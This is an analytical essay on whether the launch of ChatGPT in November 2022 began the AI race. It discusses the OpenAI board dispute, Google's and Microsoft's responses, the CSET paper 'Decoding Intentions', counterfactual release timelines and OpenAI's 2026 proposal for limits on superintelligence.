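Toner's account of the launch also resembles other complaints the directors made about Altman. *The Optimist* (Hagey, 2025), a biography of Altman based on more than two hundred interviews according to its publisher, covers the dispute in detail. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, gives two examples involving GPT-4. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to the model, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell the directors that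 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Toner was a party to the dispute, so these examples are not fully independent support for her account.

The kindest explanation is that Altman thought a free demo of an old model was too minor to bring to the board. That would fit the low expectations of most of his staff, but it fits less well with Lightcap's recollection that the executives had found the decision important enough to fill an entire meeting.

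## Whether the launch started the AI race

Journalists and researchers often date the AI race from the launch of ChatGPT. Roose's column of February 2023 ran under a headline about ChatGPT kicking off an "A.I. arms race". Willison, who linked to the column on 19 February 2023, concluded that OpenAI had released the chatbot mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. His summary fits poorly with the headline, because a company that fears being upstaged already has competitors. The Guardian's reviewer of Hagey's *The Optimist* later wrote that the launch "fired the starting gun".

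Olson, who put *Hello, ChatGPT* in a part of her book called "The Race", draws the lesson that Google had invented much of the technology but was too slow and too protective of its business to release it. She adds that this slowness also protected the public from some of the risks.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery uses ChatGPT's unexpected success to explain OpenAI's internal troubles. He sees OpenAI as an accidental consumer technology company. In his March 2025 interview with Altman, he linked the departure of well-known staff to the fact that "no one signed up to be a consumer product company". His argument is about how success affected one company, so it would hold even if the AI race had begun years earlier.

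On the launch's fourth anniversary, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan called it a watershed in human civilisation that nobody could have foreseen. But the same article recalls that Altman predicted the direction AI would take on launch day, though he gave no dates. He expected assistants that talk to people, then tools that carry out tasks, and finally systems that discover new knowledge.

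### How Google and Microsoft reacted

The best evidence that the launch changed other companies' behaviour comes from Google. The New York Times reported on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the launch, that Google's executives had declared a "code red". This evidence is stronger than most of what OpenAI's leaders say about their own expectations, because reporters recorded it at the time.

Google had reason to worry that chatbots could reduce its advertising revenue. Advertising made up more than 80 per cent of its parent company Alphabet's $258 billion revenue in 2021, and much of it came from advertisers who paid each time somebody clicked on a link. A search engine returns a page of links, some of them paid for, whereas ChatGPT gave a single answer with nothing to click. If people took their questions about health or shopping to a chatbot, Google would lose some of its most valuable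 searches, and it might lose them even if the chatbot was its own.

According to Olson, Google executives told staff on products with at least a billion users, such as YouTube and Gmail, that they had only months to add some form of generative AI, which produces text, images or other material. They also brought the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, into emergency meetings. In one recorded meeting, a manager said that smaller companies such as OpenAI seemed less worried about releasing radical new tools. On 6 February 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard.

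Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had built well before ChatGPT appeared. In those ten weeks, Google had mainly become more willing to release what it already had. The launch affected Google's research more slowly. Google told DeepMind, its London lab, to start work on a new series of large models called Gemini, and in April 2023 it announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group.

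Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, the day after Pichai announced Bard. Bing had about 6 per cent of the search market, so Microsoft had much more to gain than to lose from changing how people searched. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

Both companies made mistakes in public. A launch video for Bard included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Bing misreported the earnings of the clothing retailer Gap. Neither company seems to have checked its own advertising carefully, which suggests they were rushing. The errors alone do not prove haste, because chatbots of that period made such errors however long their makers waited.

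ChatGPT had less to do with Microsoft's part in the race than with Google's. Altman confirmed to Stratechery that the new Bing was the first public release of GPT-4. Microsoft could hardly have built a search product around an unfamiliar model in the ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. The disputed test of GPT-4 in India that Hagey describes also suggests that Microsoft was already preparing to use the model. ChatGPT may have led Microsoft to announce the new Bing sooner, and it certainly gave the announcement a larger audience.

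The investment that followed is also hard to attribute to the launch alone. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, but The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that the companies were in advanced talks about more funding. ChatGPT's clearest contribution was to show skeptical investors that ordinary people would pay for a language model. Its $20-a-month subscription, ChatGPT Plus, brought in an estimated $200 million in 2023.

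### The dispute over *Decoding Intentions*

*Decoding Intentions* makes the most careful version of the charge against OpenAI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published the paper, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, in October 2023. Toner worked at CSET and was still a director of OpenAI at the time.

Most of the paper is about governments. It asks how a country or company can convince others of its intentions when talk is cheap. The authors' answer is a "costly signal", a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to keep its word. They describe four kinds:

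- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, as with a commitment to keep submitting to inspection.
- **Reducible costs** come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time through its later actions.

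ChatGPT appears in the last of three case studies, on companies that build language models. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compare two attempts to signal caution. One was the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks and how it had been tested. Researchers thought well of it, but the authors argue that it did little to persuade a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They write that the launch created a sense of urgency in the large technology companies, and that competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. They cite a "green lane" that Google created to approve products faster. They compare this rush with the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

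"Decoding Intentions" contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude. It treats the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and argues that by waiting, the company showed it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

The first half of this argument is well supported, at least for Google. The authors also acknowledge that OpenAI may have seen little need for detailed safety testing of ChatGPT because its customers were already using GPT-3.5. OpenAI's good intentions do not rebut their argument, because it is about the launch's effect on other companies.

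The second half is weaker. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4 and fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. A wish not to go first could explain why Anthropic waited until 30 November, but not the fifteen weeks after that, when it may have needed time to prepare a product. More importantly, a signal works only if the other side receives it. Anthropic did hold Claude back, but if the reports about the Anthropic rumour are right, executives at OpenAI, the competitor that most needed to know this, believed Claude was about to come out and hurried as a result.

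Altman objected to the paper, though apparently not to its account of events. In an email seen by The New York Times and described by Al-Sibai in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, he said the paper had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a leak of users' data. He wrote that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this", and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work on policy. Unnamed sources told the Times that Altman had also brought up removing her from the board.

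Altman was right that her words carried weight, since a regulator or journalist could reasonably take a director's criticism more seriously than an outsider's. But OpenAI's directors were responsible for its mission of benefiting humanity, and whether its launches made competitors less careful falls within that mission. In the quoted parts of the email, Altman doesn't dispute that the launch had this effect.

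Fortune (2024) reports that Toner later said the situation reached a crisis point after the paper appeared. By then, she said, the four directors who dismissed Altman had stopped believing what he told them, after years of explanations she called innocuous-sounding. On her account, the paper made an existing conflict worse.

### The competition before ChatGPT

Several companies were competing to build large language models well before November 2022. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI had worked out that better models would need far more computing power and therefore far more money. By early 2022 Nadella was excitedly telling a former colleague about GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers built on OpenAI's Codex. Olson writes that Nadella and his technology chief then raised AI in almost every review of Microsoft's products. Nadella also criticised Microsoft's researchers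 for achieving less than OpenAI's 250 people had.

When ChatGPT appeared, at least three companies had a capable chatbot or a stronger model that the public could not use. Google had called itself an "AI-first" company since 2016 and had invented the transformer, the design behind all the GPT models. About two years before ChatGPT's launch, its researchers had built Meena, a chatbot that Olson considers not very different from ChatGPT. Google kept Meena from the public and had not released LaMDA as a general chatbot either. OpenAI already had GPT-4, and Anthropic had an early version of Claude.

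There was also some competition over releases before ChatGPT. The image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were rivals, and Meta had released BlenderBot and Galactica.

The race to build stronger AI systems sooner was already under way when ChatGPT launched, and OpenAI's decision to launch was itself partly a move in that race, if the accounts of the rumour are right. The launch more plausibly started the race to release chatbots to the public. Google had been able to keep LaMDA in the laboratory with little visible disadvantage, but after the launch, each month it waited seemed to be one in which its users might get used to a competitor's product.

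The launch also made the competition public. Thompson recalls that in October 2022 he and two investors started a series of interviews about AI because hardly anyone knew what the models could do and people needed to build products with them. A month later, millions of people could see this for themselves through ChatGPT. Politicians, investors and company boards could now ask why a company had nothing similar, which was harder when the best systems were secret.

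It is hardest to measure how much the launch sped up model development. Google reorganised its laboratories and ordered new models, which probably brought forward some of its work. But GPT-4 already existed, and OpenAI would have released it even without ChatGPT, so Google would have had to respond to that instead.

### If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4

Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had planned to release a GPT-4 chatbot in January 2023. If OpenAI had kept to that plan, the first popular chatbot would have arrived 32 to 62 days later than it did.

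In fact GPT-4 came out on 14 March, 104 days after ChatGPT. It is not clear whether January or March is the better guide to when GPT-4 would have come out without ChatGPT. ChatGPT took engineers and computing power away from other projects, so GPT-4 might have been ready sooner without it. But January may have been too optimistic from the start, because companies often miss planned release dates. A delay of between one month and three and a half months covers both possibilities.

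Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's launch. If Google had taken as long to respond to a GPT-4 chatbot, a January release would have led to an announcement between 10 March and 9 April 2023, and a March release to one around 21 May. These dates assume that nothing else would have alarmed Google before then, which is doubtful. The new Bing, which used GPT-4 and targeted Google's search business, might well have appeared in February anyway.

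The start of the public race would therefore have moved by a few months at most, but it might have been more sudden. Altman says that launching ChatGPT with GPT-4 would have been a "mega, mega viral moment". Google would have faced a product much further ahead of LaMDA, with less time to adjust. However, the first chatbot to reach a mass audience would have been more thoroughly prepared.

A rival could also have released a popular chatbot first. Anthropic had one, Claude, and if it had become popular in late 2022, it would still have shown that the public wanted chatbots. OpenAI could then have responded with GPT-4 within months. But Anthropic lacked OpenAI's close ties to Microsoft, which Olson says made the threat to Google more serious, so Google might not have declared a code red until Microsoft entered the race.

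If Google had released LaMDA first, it would have controlled how quickly a chatbot reached its search page, where it had the most to lose. Microsoft and OpenAI probably would not have held back, since they would still have had GPT-4 and Nadella said he had waited years for a chance to challenge Google in search.

Meta released BlenderBot and then Galactica before ChatGPT came out, and neither made Google declare an emergency. Releasing a chatbot was not enough to set off a public race, because people also had to like it. A different chatbot in ChatGPT's place might have failed too, and the race to release would then not have started until the next one.

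These alternatives weaken the claim that OpenAI alone caused the race, but they do not remove its responsibility for how the race began. Any company could say that a competitor would have released something similar within months, and if they all reason this way, each has an excuse to hurry. A few more months could also have helped the people preparing for the consequences, including OpenAI's safety staff.

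### How OpenAI describes it now

On 30 November 2026, four years after the launch, Altman wrote on X that AI had come a long way from the "bumbling preview" of 2022 (Kanchwala, 2026, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). "Bumbling" describes the chatbot's quality, whereas "low-key" had described how little fuss OpenAI wanted to make about the release. In March 2025 Altman had already called the original model "embarrassing" and said it could "barely be coherent". That is an exaggeration, since its fluency was one of the things that impressed people in 2022, but it makes the progress since then look larger.

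The same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They also want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The 2022 launch post put more weight on learning from a system after its release.

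Altman and Brockman argue that companies need shared rules because without them a cautious company may fall behind. According to Kanchwala, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It gives the example of September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The rumour about Anthropic in November 2022 reportedly created a similar problem.

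The proposal serves OpenAI's commercial interests as well as its stated aims, because the rules would hold back its rivals whenever it chose to be careful. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.
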